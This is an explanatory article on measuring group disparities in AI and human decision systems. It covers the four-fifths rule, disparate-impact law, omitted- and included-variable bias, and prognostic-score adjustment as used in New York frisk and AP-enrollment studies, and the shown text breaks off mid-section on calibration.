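# Sensitivity bounds for unmeasured confounding in audits of AI decision systems: how far one prognostic score supports like-for-like group comparisons

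## What group audits of AI decisions measure, and why raw gaps mislead

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use AI systems to score and screen people, sometimes leaving the final decision to a human official. An audit for group disparities examines whether the resulting approvals, interviews or admissions differ between groups, such as Black and White loan applicants. Most audits start by counting how many people in each group the system selected. That count is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because groups may differ in ways that properly bear on the decision, and the system may also rely on factors that should not affect it.

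A more demanding audit tests whether the system treats people alike when they are alike in the respect that should matter. Researchers have applied that standard to human decisions, including police searches and the enrollment of students in advanced mathematics courses. They estimate each person's chance of success if selected and compare groups at equal values of that estimate. They then calculate how far unrecorded information could shift the result. It is unclear whether this method also works for deployed AI systems, largely because the auditor lacks relevant information, including how the people whom the system turned away would have fared.

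### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The variable A equals 1 if the audited system selects a person and 0 if it does not, and C is the person's group. The audited system may be the AI system alone or the AI system together with a human decider. The raw gap is the unadjusted difference in selection rates between groups.

Auditors often use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants. The raw gap is 23 percentage points and the ratio is 67/90, or 74%. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this benefit would fail.

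The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies issued in 1978. Employers had to show that a hiring test was valid only if it had an adverse impact, so the agencies needed a way to decide which tests did. They offered the ratio as a rule of thumb for their own enforcement work and declined to apply it to individual complaints. Courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal standard. Raghavan and Kim explain that plaintiffs have won with ratios above 80% and lost with ratios below it.

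Raw gaps can mislead when samples are small. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, women's hiring rate is 67% of men's, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would turn the adverse impact against men. The same rates among 100 men and 100 women would be much stronger evidence of a difference. Courts therefore look to significance tests, such as Fisher's exact test, which estimate how easily chance could have produced the difference. A recruitment drive can also change the ratio by changing who applies, even if the screening tool stays the same.

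New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of count. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor reports the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, and divides each rate by that of the most-selected category to get an "impact ratio". If the tool produces a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require any measure of how well candidates would have done the job. Readers therefore can't tell from a published ratio of 74% whether the tool screens out equally able people or the ratio reflects some difference in the pool.

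### The legal position in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns a decision maker's motive, from disparate impact, which concerns the effects of a practice whatever the motive. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. Courts and agencies have also applied the theory to lending, housing and age discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*

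A Title VII claim proceeds in three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. Second, the employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Third, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less adverse effect. Raw gaps belong to the first step. In the supplement to *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues place comparisons of people with equal chances of success in the second step, where the parties dispute whether the practice is justified.

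In Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump committed the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to deprioritize its enforcement. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and several other departments followed, according to a table compiled by the law firm Ogletree. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules effective July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

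The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made the fullest legal argument for the change in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). The office reasoned that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to adjust their decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department had to choose between using promotion exam results that favored White candidates and discarding them because of that disparity. The office reads disparate impact as a tool that should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and other selection procedures are presumed to be job-related.

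Part of this complaint concerns raw statistics, which the Supreme Court had already found insufficient in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* in 1989. Comparing equally qualified people avoids that part because it excludes gaps explained by differences in qualification. Such a comparison would still carry less weight under the office's reading than under the older one, because an employer could defend a practice by showing only a loose connection to the job.

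The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The National Law Review also reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive portions of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The rescission would take effect in January 2027.

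Lawsuits are challenging both looser and stricter fair-lending rules. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the new credit rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

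European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once the AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems apply, providers of tools for recruitment, credit scoring or school admission will also have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Neither law sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths, so in Europe too, disputes soon move from the size of a gap to its justification.

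### How a raw gap misleads in both directions

Suppose a lender has two kinds of applicant: strong ones, with a 90% chance of repaying, and weak ones, with a 60% chance. Its system approves 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, regardless of group. Half the applicants in group 0 are strong, so the system approves 50% of that group. Only a quarter of those in group 1 are strong, so it approves 35%. The raw gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 70%, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the system treats equally creditworthy people identically.

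In another version of this example, three-quarters of group 1 are strong, and the system approves only 60% of them while still approving 80% of strong applicants in group 0. The rest of the example is unchanged. Group 1's approval rate is then 50%, the same as group 0's. The raw gap is zero and the ratio is 100%, yet a strong applicant from group 1 is 20 percentage points less likely to be approved than an equally strong applicant from group 0.

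Both failures are cases of omitted-variable bias, the error that comes from not adjusting for something relevant to the decision's legitimate aim. Here the omitted variable is the chance of repayment.

Some auditors instead compare error rates, such as the share of would-be repayers who were refused. This comparison also misleads in the first case above, where treatment was even-handed. The system rejects 44% of would-be repayers in group 0 and 60% in group 1, only because more of those in group 1 come from the weak category. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality, and Jung and colleagues reject error-rate measures because of it. They judge people by their chances before the decision rather than by the later outcome.

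Adjusting for more variables can address an omitted variable, but it can also introduce bias. The usual statistical test for disparate treatment is a "kitchen-sink" regression, in which an analyst predicts the decision from group membership and every other recorded characteristic, then treats the remaining effect of group as a sign of discrimination. Adjusting for a characteristic that the decision's aim does not justify can make a real disparity disappear, an error called included-variable bias.

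*Griggs* is the standard illustration. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. Jung and colleagues reduce the case to a toy model with four variables. C = 1 denotes a Black employee and C = 0 a White one. H = 1 denotes a diploma. E is experience, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to race or diploma. A = 1 denotes promotion, and its probability is

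Pr(A = 1 | E, H) = E × H.

Nobody without a diploma gets promoted, and among diploma holders the chance rises with experience. Half the employees are Black, half hold diplomas, and the correlation between being Black and holding a diploma is ρ. The share of employees who hold diplomas is therefore (1 + ρ)/2 among Black employees and (1 − ρ)/2 among White employees.

Take ρ = −0.4. Then 30% of Black employees have a diploma, against 70% of White employees. At a given level of experience e, the promotion rate is 0.3e for Black employees and 0.7e for White employees, a difference of −0.4e, or ρe in general. Average experience is one half, so the average gap at equal experience is

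ρ/2 = −0.2.

In this model, 15% of Black employees and 35% of White employees are promoted, a raw gap of 20 percentage points. The gap between Black and White employees with the same experience is also 20 percentage points, because experience does not differ by race in the model.

The gap disappears if the analyst also controls for the diploma. Among diploma holders with experience e, both groups have a promotion rate of e, and nobody without a diploma is promoted. In a regression of promotion on experience, diploma, their product and race, the coefficient on race therefore tends to zero as the sample grows. The analyst has modeled the company's decisions correctly but missed the harm, because the harm operates through the diploma and the regression compares people with the same diploma status. If the analyst drops the diploma from the regression, the coefficient on race tends to ρ/2.

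An experiment on the decision maker would also miss it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés identical except for the name, and White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The Duke Power of the toy model would have given two such résumés the same answer. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes such experiments as tests of blindness, which check whether the decision maker uses race directly. It suggests that holding many attributes constant arguably yields only a lower bound on discrimination. An auditor who swaps the group label in an AI system's input and sees no change has learned little beyond whether the system uses that label directly.

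Included-variable bias also affects current policy disputes. Black students in US schools receive special education services at higher rates than White students. But once researchers control for test scores and family socioeconomic status, Black students appear to receive them too rarely. In *IDEA-Aligned Estimates of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education versus Conventional Approaches*, Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2026) argue that the adjustment alone can produce this reversal.

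Federal law bases eligibility on disability and excludes low achievement that stems from poor instruction or disadvantage, but a low test score can reflect either. If Black students have had fewer opportunities to learn, a Black student with a given low score will on average have less disability-related need than a White student with the same score, and will receive services less often even if schools treat equal need equally. Controlling for socioeconomic status removes only part of this difference. Souto-Maior and colleagues simulated data with no true gap at equal need and found that the usual regression could still produce under-representation large enough to account for all that earlier studies had reported. Simulations cannot establish that this happened in real schools, but they show that the earlier estimates are not straightforward evidence of under-service.

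They tested E-values and Oster bounds, two common checks on how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a finding. These checks often looked most reassuring when the estimate was furthest from the truth. They offer little protection to an auditor who has adjusted for the wrong variables, because they are designed to address missing ones.

The *Griggs* model counts experience but not the diploma. Real characteristics are seldom so easy to classify. A diploma probably predicts job performance at least slightly, even among workers with equal experience, so an auditor who must either include it or leave it out will be wrong either way. Jung and colleagues propose replacing the list of permitted variables with a single quantity, the chance of success if selected. A diploma then counts only to the extent that it changes that chance. This is the prognostic score, R, which some researchers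 call risk or preparedness. The like-for-like gap is the difference in selection between groups among people with the same R.

### Outcomes that nobody records

The prognostic score needs an outcome to predict, and for many people no outcome exists. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Selective labels is the name for this situation, in which records of outcomes cover only the people who were selected. Jung and colleagues set out the problem in a form that applies to human and algorithmic decisions alike. In the notation used from here on, its elements are:

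| Symbol | Name | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Selection | 1 if the system approves the applicant, 0 if not |
| C | Group | The applicant's protected group |
| X | System inputs | Everything that feeds the decision, such as credit score and bank balance |
| Z | Auditor's covariates | What the auditor can see, perhaps the credit score alone; Z may omit parts of X or add to it |
| Y | Outcome | 1 if the applicant would repay the loan once approved, 0 if not; recorded only when A = 1 |
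| R | Prognostic score | The chance, judged before the decision, that Y = 1 if the system approves the applicant |
| R-hat | Estimated score | The auditor's estimate of R |

The natural way to estimate R is to fit a model of repayment to the approved applicants and apply it to everyone. This relies on ignorability, the assumption that selection carries no further information about the outcome once the auditor has accounted for the recorded covariates. If X contains everything that feeds the decision, approval carries no further information about repayment among people with the same X, but the auditor needs this to hold among people with the same Z.

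Suppose each group has 100 applicants, all with the same credit score. The auditor sees only that score, but the lender's system also uses bank balances. It approves everyone with a healthy balance, who each have a 90% chance of repaying, and rejects everyone with a thin balance, who each have a 60% chance. Sixty applicants in group 0 have healthy balances, compared with 30 in group 1. Because approved borrowers in both groups repay 90% of the time, the auditor assigns R-hat = 0.9 to all 200 applicants. Approval rates at that score are 60% and 30%, so the like-for-like gap appears to be 30 points. The true gap is zero, because in both groups the system approves everyone whose R is 0.9 and no one whose R is 0.6.

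The bank balance is an unmeasured confounder, which is an unrecorded factor, written u, that affects both selection and outcome. If it had been irrelevant to repayment, the 30 points would have been a genuine disparity, and adjusting for the balance would have hidden it, as adjusting for the diploma did in *Griggs*. From the records of approved applicants, the auditor cannot tell whether the balance matters to repayment, because every approved applicant has a healthy one. But the auditor can state a limit on how much unrecorded factors might matter and report a sensitivity bound, which is the whole range of like-for-like gaps consistent with the data and that limit.

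Estimation also requires overlap, meaning that people with given covariates have some chance of being selected and some chance of being rejected. The chance of selection matters most for learning about repayment, because no outcomes are missing where the lender approves everyone. If the lender never approves anyone with a credit score under 580, it has no repayment records for such people, and any R-hat the auditor assigns them is extrapolated from applicants with higher scores. Loan officers who disagree or make exceptions leave at least a few records below such a cut-off, whereas an automated system that applies it strictly may leave none.

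## How equal-score comparison was done for police stops and school enrollment

Researchers have twice used New York City records to compare groups at equal prognostic scores. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) developed the method, called risk-adjusted regression, and applied it to police officers' decisions to frisk pedestrians. *Differences in Academic Preparedness Do Not Fully Explain Black–White Enrollment Disparities* (Souto-Maior and Shroff, 2024) adapted it to enrollment in advanced high school mathematics. Ravi Shroff is an author of both papers, so they are not independent tests of the method. In both settings, people made the decisions, and the researchers used machine learning only to estimate the score.

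### From recorded outcomes to a gap at equal score

The first step is the one already described for lending. The auditor fits a model of the outcome to selected people only, using every recorded characteristic, to estimate

Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, C, Z).

The auditor then uses the model to give everyone a score, R-hat, relying on ignorability for the people whom the system rejected.

The second step regresses selection on group and R-hat alone, without the individual characteristics that went into the score. The legal scholar Ian Ayres had earlier suggested keeping doubtful controls in the regression but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues point out that such caps would be hard to choose and defend. With a fitted score, the outcome data determine how much each characteristic counts.

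Jung and colleagues define the gap they want to estimate without reference to any regression. At each value r of the score, they take the log-odds of selection in group 1 and subtract the log-odds in group 0. They then average these differences over the distribution of scores in the whole population:

Δ = ∫ [logit Pr(A = 1 | C = 1, R = r) − logit Pr(A = 1 | C = 0, R = r)] f(r) dr.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and logit p is the natural logarithm of those odds. The density of the score across all groups combined is f. Raising e to the power Δ gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that group 1's odds of selection are, on average, twice those of group 0 at the same score.

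Consider the earlier lending example in which both groups had a 50% approval rate but strong applicants in group 1 fared worse. At R = 0.9 the system approves 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. Those are odds of 1.5 and 4, so the difference in log-odds is −0.98. At R = 0.6 it approves 20% of each group, and the difference is zero. If the groups are the same size, 62.5% of all applicants are strong, so

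Δ = 0.625 × (−0.98) + 0.375 × 0 = −0.61.

The odds ratio at equal score is therefore 0.54, while the raw odds ratio is exactly 1.

Real scores take too many values for an auditor to compare selection rates at each one. Jung and colleagues therefore approximate Δ with a logistic regression,

logit Pr(A = 1 | C, R) = θ_C + g(R),

where θ is zero for the reference group and the other group's θ is the estimate of Δ. The function g describes how selection changes with the score, and the auditor has to choose its form. A straight line in logit R suits a decision maker who becomes steadily more willing to select as the chance of success rises. It suits a lender with a strict cut-off badly, because approval then jumps from almost never to almost always. For that case Jung and colleagues suggest sorting the scores into bins and giving each bin its own constant.

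The regression also assumes that the group difference in log-odds is the same at every score. That assumption fails in the lending example, where the whole gap is among strong applicants. A regression with one bin for each type of applicant would give an odds ratio of about 0.50 instead of 0.54. Jung and colleagues later measured the gap with linear regression, whose coefficients are easier to interpret because they are differences in selection rates.

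### Frisks by New York police, 2008–2011

Police officers in the United States may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may frisk the person, patting down the outer clothing, if they believe the person is armed. In 2013 a federal court held in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's police had carried out such stops with racial animus. Jung and colleagues reanalyzed 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011 to look for unjustified disparate impact, which the court had not focused on.

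They studied the decision to frisk because its purpose is clear, to protect officers by finding weapons, and because officers record whether they found one. A equals 1 if the officer frisked the person, and Y equals 1 if a frisk would turn up a weapon. Being selected for a frisk is a burden, so an odds ratio above 1 means harsher treatment.

New York officers complete a standard form after every stop, recording the time and place, the person's age, gender and race, the suspected crime, and the reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge". Jung and colleagues fitted a model of weapon recovery to the stops that led to a frisk, out of roughly one million stops in 2008 and 2009. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then used the model to score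 everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not, and ran the second-step regression on these roughly 1.2 million stops.

The model had an AUC of 0.81 on the later stops, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen person with a weapon above a randomly chosen person without one 81% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Its predictions also matched the rate of weapon recovery across ages, races, genders and precincts. These checks can cover only the people whom officers frisked, because nobody knows what the others were carrying.

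The estimated risk that a stopped pedestrian was carrying a weapon was low. Black pedestrians had the lowest average, at 1.5%, followed by Hispanic pedestrians at 1.7% and White pedestrians at 2.7%. Even the highest estimated risks were only about 10%.

Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Before adjustment, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that White pedestrians had. This odds ratio fell to about 1.2 when the regression included every characteristic recorded before the frisk, but it was about 2 at equal risk. Doubling the odds would raise a White pedestrian's chance of being frisked from 44% to 61%. The estimates barely changed when Jung and colleagues replaced the straight line in logit R with ten bins or a smooth curve.

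These figures treat the chance of finding a weapon as the only legitimate reason for a frisk. A police department might reply that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighborhoods, or that frisks take fewer resources where many officers are already on patrol. To allow for these reasons, Jung and colleagues added the precinct and the type of location, such as public housing or public transit, to the second-step regression. The odds ratio for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2.0, and the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6.

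This check favors the police because location is only loosely related to how useful a frisk is. Controlling for it can bring back some included-variable bias and make the disparity look too small. The Black–White gap therefore holds even if one accepts the neighborhood argument, but some of the Hispanic–White gap may depend on rejecting it.

A single average can also hide how the gap between groups varies with the score. When Jung and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each race, they found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than White pedestrians at every level of risk. Weighting the scores differently would therefore change the size of the gap with White pedestrians but not its direction.

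Black and Hispanic pedestrians are harder to compare. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often at low risk and Black pedestrians more often at high risk, so the sign of the average difference depends on how much weight each risk level gets. Jung and colleagues knew of no settled legal rule for choosing the weights. Frisk rates also varied rather little with risk, and officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time.

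### A simulation with a known answer

Nobody knows the true gap in the real stops, so Jung and colleagues built an artificial population in which they could calculate it. They drew ten million combinations of race and other characteristics from the police data. For each, they simulated a frisk decision and whether any frisk found a weapon. The probabilities came from models fitted to the real data without using race. For each person, they added the same small random term to both probabilities, so that people with identical records differed slightly.

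Since they had set every person's R, they could compute the true gap directly. The odds ratio was 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Race had no direct role in the simulated frisks. The disparities arose because the frisks were poorly matched to the risk that a pedestrian had a weapon, much as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* was poorly matched to job performance.

Next they took 100,000 of these stops and analyzed them without the true scores, as an outside researcher would. The regression with all covariates showed similar frisk rates across races, which correctly indicated that race was not a direct factor but did not reveal the disparate impact. For the equal-score analysis, they fitted the weapon model on half the sample and measured the gap on the other half. The measured gap was almost identical to the true value for both groups.

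To account for uncertainty in the estimated score, R-hat, they repeated both steps on 100 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data with replacement. A standard error from the second regression alone would have left out that uncertainty.

The simulation is good evidence that the two steps recover the intended quantity when the records contain nearly everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. The artificial data met that condition by design, apart from the small random term. A real officer may react to an evasive answer or a change of tone and not record it on the form. Jung and colleagues examined that possibility separately, and the gaps in the real data remained when they allowed for as much unrecorded influence as they considered plausible.

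### Enrollment in advanced mathematics

Advanced Placement (AP) courses offer high school students college-level work, and those who do well on the exams can often earn college credit. Souto-Maior and Shroff wanted to know whether Black students in New York City's public schools took fewer AP mathematics courses only because they were less prepared. Earlier researchers had controlled for different sets of grades and test scores and reached conflicting answers.

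The sample was 42,469 students in 115 high schools who entered ninth grade in 2011 or 2012. Each school had at least one Black and one White student from those cohorts and some enrollment in AP mathematics. The students had all advanced exactly one grade a year from seventh to twelfth grade and finished in one of the 115 schools. Fewer than half of the ninth-graders who started in these schools in 2012 met those conditions, although such students accounted for about four-fifths of AP mathematics enrollment. The findings therefore don't cover students who dropped out or repeated a grade.

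A equals 1 if a student enrolled in at least one AP calculus or statistics course in eleventh or twelfth grade. Souto-Maior and Shroff defined success as passing at least one AP mathematics exam. Their version of R, which they call academic preparedness, is the student's chance, as of the start of eleventh grade, of passing if the student took both a course and an exam.

Ignorability has to hold for both enrolling in the course and taking the exam, because some students do one without the other. Souto-Maior and Shroff had complete information on only 8,957 students, or 21.1% of the sample. Another 2.8% enrolled without taking an exam, 1.8% took an exam without enrolling, and 74.3% did neither.

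For the score they again used boosted decision trees, which they trained on 90% of the students with complete information. The inputs included:

- grades, credits, attendance and suspensions from ninth and tenth grade
- state mathematics and English test results from seventh and eighth grade
- age, sex, home language and eligibility for subsidized lunch
- the school's identity, resources and past AP results.

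The model excludes race so that disadvantages that arise later, in the AP classroom, would not lower a student's measured preparedness. On the remaining 10% of students with complete information, it had an AUC of 0.877, and its predictions were well calibrated across racial groups. As with the frisks, these results describe people whose outcomes are on record, here about a fifth of the sample.

The second step was the regression

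logit Pr(A = 1 | C, R, school) = θ_0 + θ_C + θ_1 logit R + θ_school.

The last term is a school fixed effect, a separate constant for each school. It restricts the comparison to students in the same school, so the estimate excludes any disadvantage from Black students attending schools with fewer AP places. This suits a study of how schools place their own students, but an auditor studying access across the whole city would need a different regression. The police study used location as an additional check, whereas the main estimate here includes the school.

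About 24% of White students and 13% of Black students in the sample enrolled. Within the same school, Black students' odds of enrolling were 0.45 times those of White students before adjustment for preparedness. Adjusting for preparedness raised the ratio to 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.77. At that ratio, if a White student had a 24% chance of enrolling, an equally prepared Black student at the same school would have about an 18% chance.

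Enrollment depended on preparedness, with each one-unit rise in logit R multiplying the odds of enrolling by 2.38. The remaining gap also persisted in a sensitivity analysis for unrecorded factors.

Souto-Maior and Shroff also tried defining success as passing every AP mathematics exam a student took, and the findings were virtually identical. This was to be expected, because most students with known outcomes took only one exam, and the change affected fewer than 5% of the group.

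### Why the controls change the answer

Souto-Maior and Shroff ran two conventional regressions for comparison. The fuller one included the student's school, social background, test scores, attendance, suspensions, and grades in English, science and mathematics. The narrower one kept the school and social background but limited the academic measures to high school mathematics. The table gives the odds ratios from both studies, with White people as the reference group. Unfavorable treatment means higher odds of being frisked or lower odds of being enrolled, so it appears as a ratio above 1 on the left and below 1 on the right.

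| Adjustment | Frisks, Black (Jung and colleagues) | Frisks, Hispanic | AP enrollment, Black (Souto-Maior and Shroff) | AP enrollment, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (within school for AP) | about 1.7 | about 1.7 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Fullest set of covariates | about 1.2 | about 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Selected covariates | – | – | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Prognostic score (within school for AP) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
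| Prognostic score and location | 2.0 | 1.6 | – | – |

Neither conventional regression showed a statistically significant gap between Black and White students. A researcher relying on them could have concluded that preparation explains the whole difference in enrollment.

Adjusting for the score widened the raw racial gap in frisk rates and narrowed the one in school enrollment. White pedestrians were more likely than Black pedestrians to be carrying a weapon, which would have justified frisking them more often, but officers frisked them less often. White students were better prepared on average, which accounted for part of the enrollment gap.

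Both research teams attribute the difference between adjusting for the score and adjusting for all the covariates to included-variable bias. For example, officers often cited furtive movements, which were correlated with race but poorly predicted weapons. Adjusting for these movements removes from the estimate part of the disparity that officers created by acting on them. The bias remained even though Jung and colleagues had dropped hair and eye color, the most obvious stand-ins for race.

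Something similar may have happened in the schools. In the fullest regression, students who had completed both geometry and Algebra II by the end of tenth grade had 2.8 times the odds of enrolling compared with students who had not but had equal grades and test scores. Part of that advantage presumably reflects better preparation. But if schools also require the course sequence for entry, and that requirement is stricter than exam results justify, the regression counts any racial gap the requirement produces as legitimate. Souto-Maior and Shroff do not estimate how much of the gap comes from such requirements.

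Part of any change between odds ratios can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose half of each group is strong and half is weak, and a lender approves 80% of strong and 20% of weak applicants in group 0. If the odds of approval in group 1 are half as large at each level, the lender approves 67% of strong and 11% of weak applicants in that group. The overall approval rates are then 50% and 39%, which gives a raw odds ratio of 0.64, even though the odds ratio is 0.50 at each level and the groups are equally strong. Controlling for something that predicts selection tends to push an odds ratio away from 1 in this way.

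This effect cannot explain why the fullest regressions brought the ratios closer to 1, because it works in the other direction. It could explain a little of the rise from 1.7 to 2.0 in the police study, but probably not much, since frisks depended only weakly on risk.

A more serious objection is that the detailed covariates may contain real information about preparedness that the score leaves out. The school model was trained on a fifth of the students and extrapolated to the rest. If White students were better prepared than Black students with the same R-hat, the ratio of 0.70 would exaggerate the disparity, and the conventional estimates might be closer to the truth. Good calibration among exam takers makes this less likely for students who resemble them, but it cannot settle the question for the three-quarters of students who took neither a course nor an exam. Comparing regressions does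 not settle it either, because the answer depends on how wrong the scores could be.

### No estimate of the causal effect of race

Neither team claims to measure a causal effect of race. Such an effect would be the difference between how a decision maker treated someone and how he or she would have treated the same person if that person were of another race. Scholars disagree about whether this effect can be defined precisely, because race is so bound up with the rest of a person's life. The like-for-like gap compares different people who have the same chance of success but may differ in every other respect. It can be large even when the decision maker ignores race, as in the simulated frisks.

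The enrollment gap could have many sources, not all of them school decisions. Souto-Maior and Shroff mention formal entry requirements, biased teacher recommendations, differences in how much parents intervene, and students' own sense of whether they belong in an advanced class. The 30% figure combines all of these.

The enrollment comparison also depends on a judgment about motivation. The College Board's stated principle is that "all motivated and academically prepared students" should be able to enroll, but Souto-Maior and Shroff adjust only for preparedness. They argue that Black students are often reluctant to enroll because they see few Black students in such classes, so the enrollment process is partly responsible for that reluctance, and that schools should encourage prepared students who are hesitant. Someone who considers motivation a separate, legitimate ground for enrollment could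 accept their calculations and still attribute some of the remaining gap to students' choices.

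## When one score is enough to treat two people as alike

The police and enrollment studies both assume that two people with the same chance of success are alike in every way that should matter to the decision. Statisticians had already worked out when one predicted outcome can replace a long list of characteristics, mainly for studies of medical treatments. Their answer applies only partly to audits, which compare selections rather than outcomes.

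### Hansen's prognostic score

Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, proposed a simpler way to compare treated and untreated patients, who may differ in age, weight and medical history. A prognostic score condenses those characteristics into a prediction of how each patient would fare without the treatment. Researchers then compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients with the same score.

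Aikens and Baiocchi (2021), in *Assignment-Control Plots*, state the condition formally. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without treatment and X the recorded covariates. A function Ψ(X) is a prognostic score if

Y(0) ⊥ X | Ψ(X),

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among patients with the same score, age and weight then carry no further information about how they would fare untreated. Treated patients at that score may still be older than untreated ones, but the age difference no longer biases the comparison. Hansen showed that conclusions drawn at equal scores are as valid as conclusions drawn after adjusting for all the covariates. They are no more valid than that, so unrecorded factors remain a threat.

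As an illustration, Aikens and Baiocchi used data on 301,438 coronary bypass operations on women to compare deaths within 30 days between patients who had a female surgeon and those who did not. They fitted the prognostic model to 14,726 operations without a female surgeon, so every score for a female surgeon's patient was an extrapolation. They left those 14,726 operations out of the comparison so that no patient in it had been used to fit the model.

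An audit extrapolates from selected people to rejected ones. The police study fitted its model on stops from some years and scored stops from others. Souto-Maior and Shroff scored every student in their sample, including the roughly 8,000 whose exam results had trained the model. They chose the model's settings by cross-validation, which limits overfitting, but those students' scores may still be closer to their actual results than other students' scores would be to theirs.

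For a yes-or-no outcome, the true prognostic score automatically meets the audit's version of Hansen's condition. If R = Pr(Y = 1 | X), everyone with R = 0.7 has a 70% chance of success whatever their values of X, so Y ⊥ X | R. A single score can fail the condition when the outcome has more than two values, such as the lender's loss. Two borrowers may be equally likely to default, but if one would default in the first month and the other in the last, the lender's losses would differ in a way that the chance of repayment doesn't capture.

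### Selection can still vary at equal score

In a medical study, the score predicts the outcome that researchers later compare, but in an audit it predicts Y while the comparison concerns A. Hansen's condition does not require people with the same score to have the same chance of selection, and the audit measures how far those chances differ by group.

Suppose that, among applicants with R = 0.8, a lender's system approves 90% of homeowners and 50% of renters, although both are equally likely to repay. In group 0, 70% of these applicants own their homes, compared with 30% in group 1. The system therefore approves 78% of the applicants in group 0 and 62% in group 1. The like-for-like gap is 16 percentage points, and all of it comes through home ownership, much as the gap in *Griggs* came through the diploma requirement.

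Comparing people with the same propensity score, a more common summary, would hide this gap. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates, so its equivalent here is Pr(A = 1 | X), which is 0.9 for every homeowner and 0.5 for every renter. At each value, the two groups have identical approval rates. Any system that decides from X alone will pass this test, however badly it uses X.

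Some statisticians prefer a summary that retains everything in the covariates relevant to either the treatment or the outcome. Choi, Tang and Li (2026) construct one in *Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Causal Inference with Continuous Treatments*. It is useful for estimating the effect of a drug's dose, for example. Because approval depends on home ownership, an auditor who used it would have to compare homeowners with homeowners and would again find no gap.

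An audit also needs fewer assumptions about group membership than a causal study would. In *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, Li and Li (2022) distinguish causal comparisons from "controlled descriptive comparisons", which describe how groups differ after adjustment without claiming that race caused the difference. A descriptive comparison does not require that race and the outcome have no unmeasured confounders. The auditor assumes ignorability for a different reason, to justify scores for people whose outcomes are missing.

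### Calibration and precision

The estimated score, R-hat, has to mean the same thing in each group. A score is calibrated within a group if, among members with R-hat = r, a share r would succeed if selected. In symbols,

E[R | R-hat = r, C = c] = r for every r and every group c.

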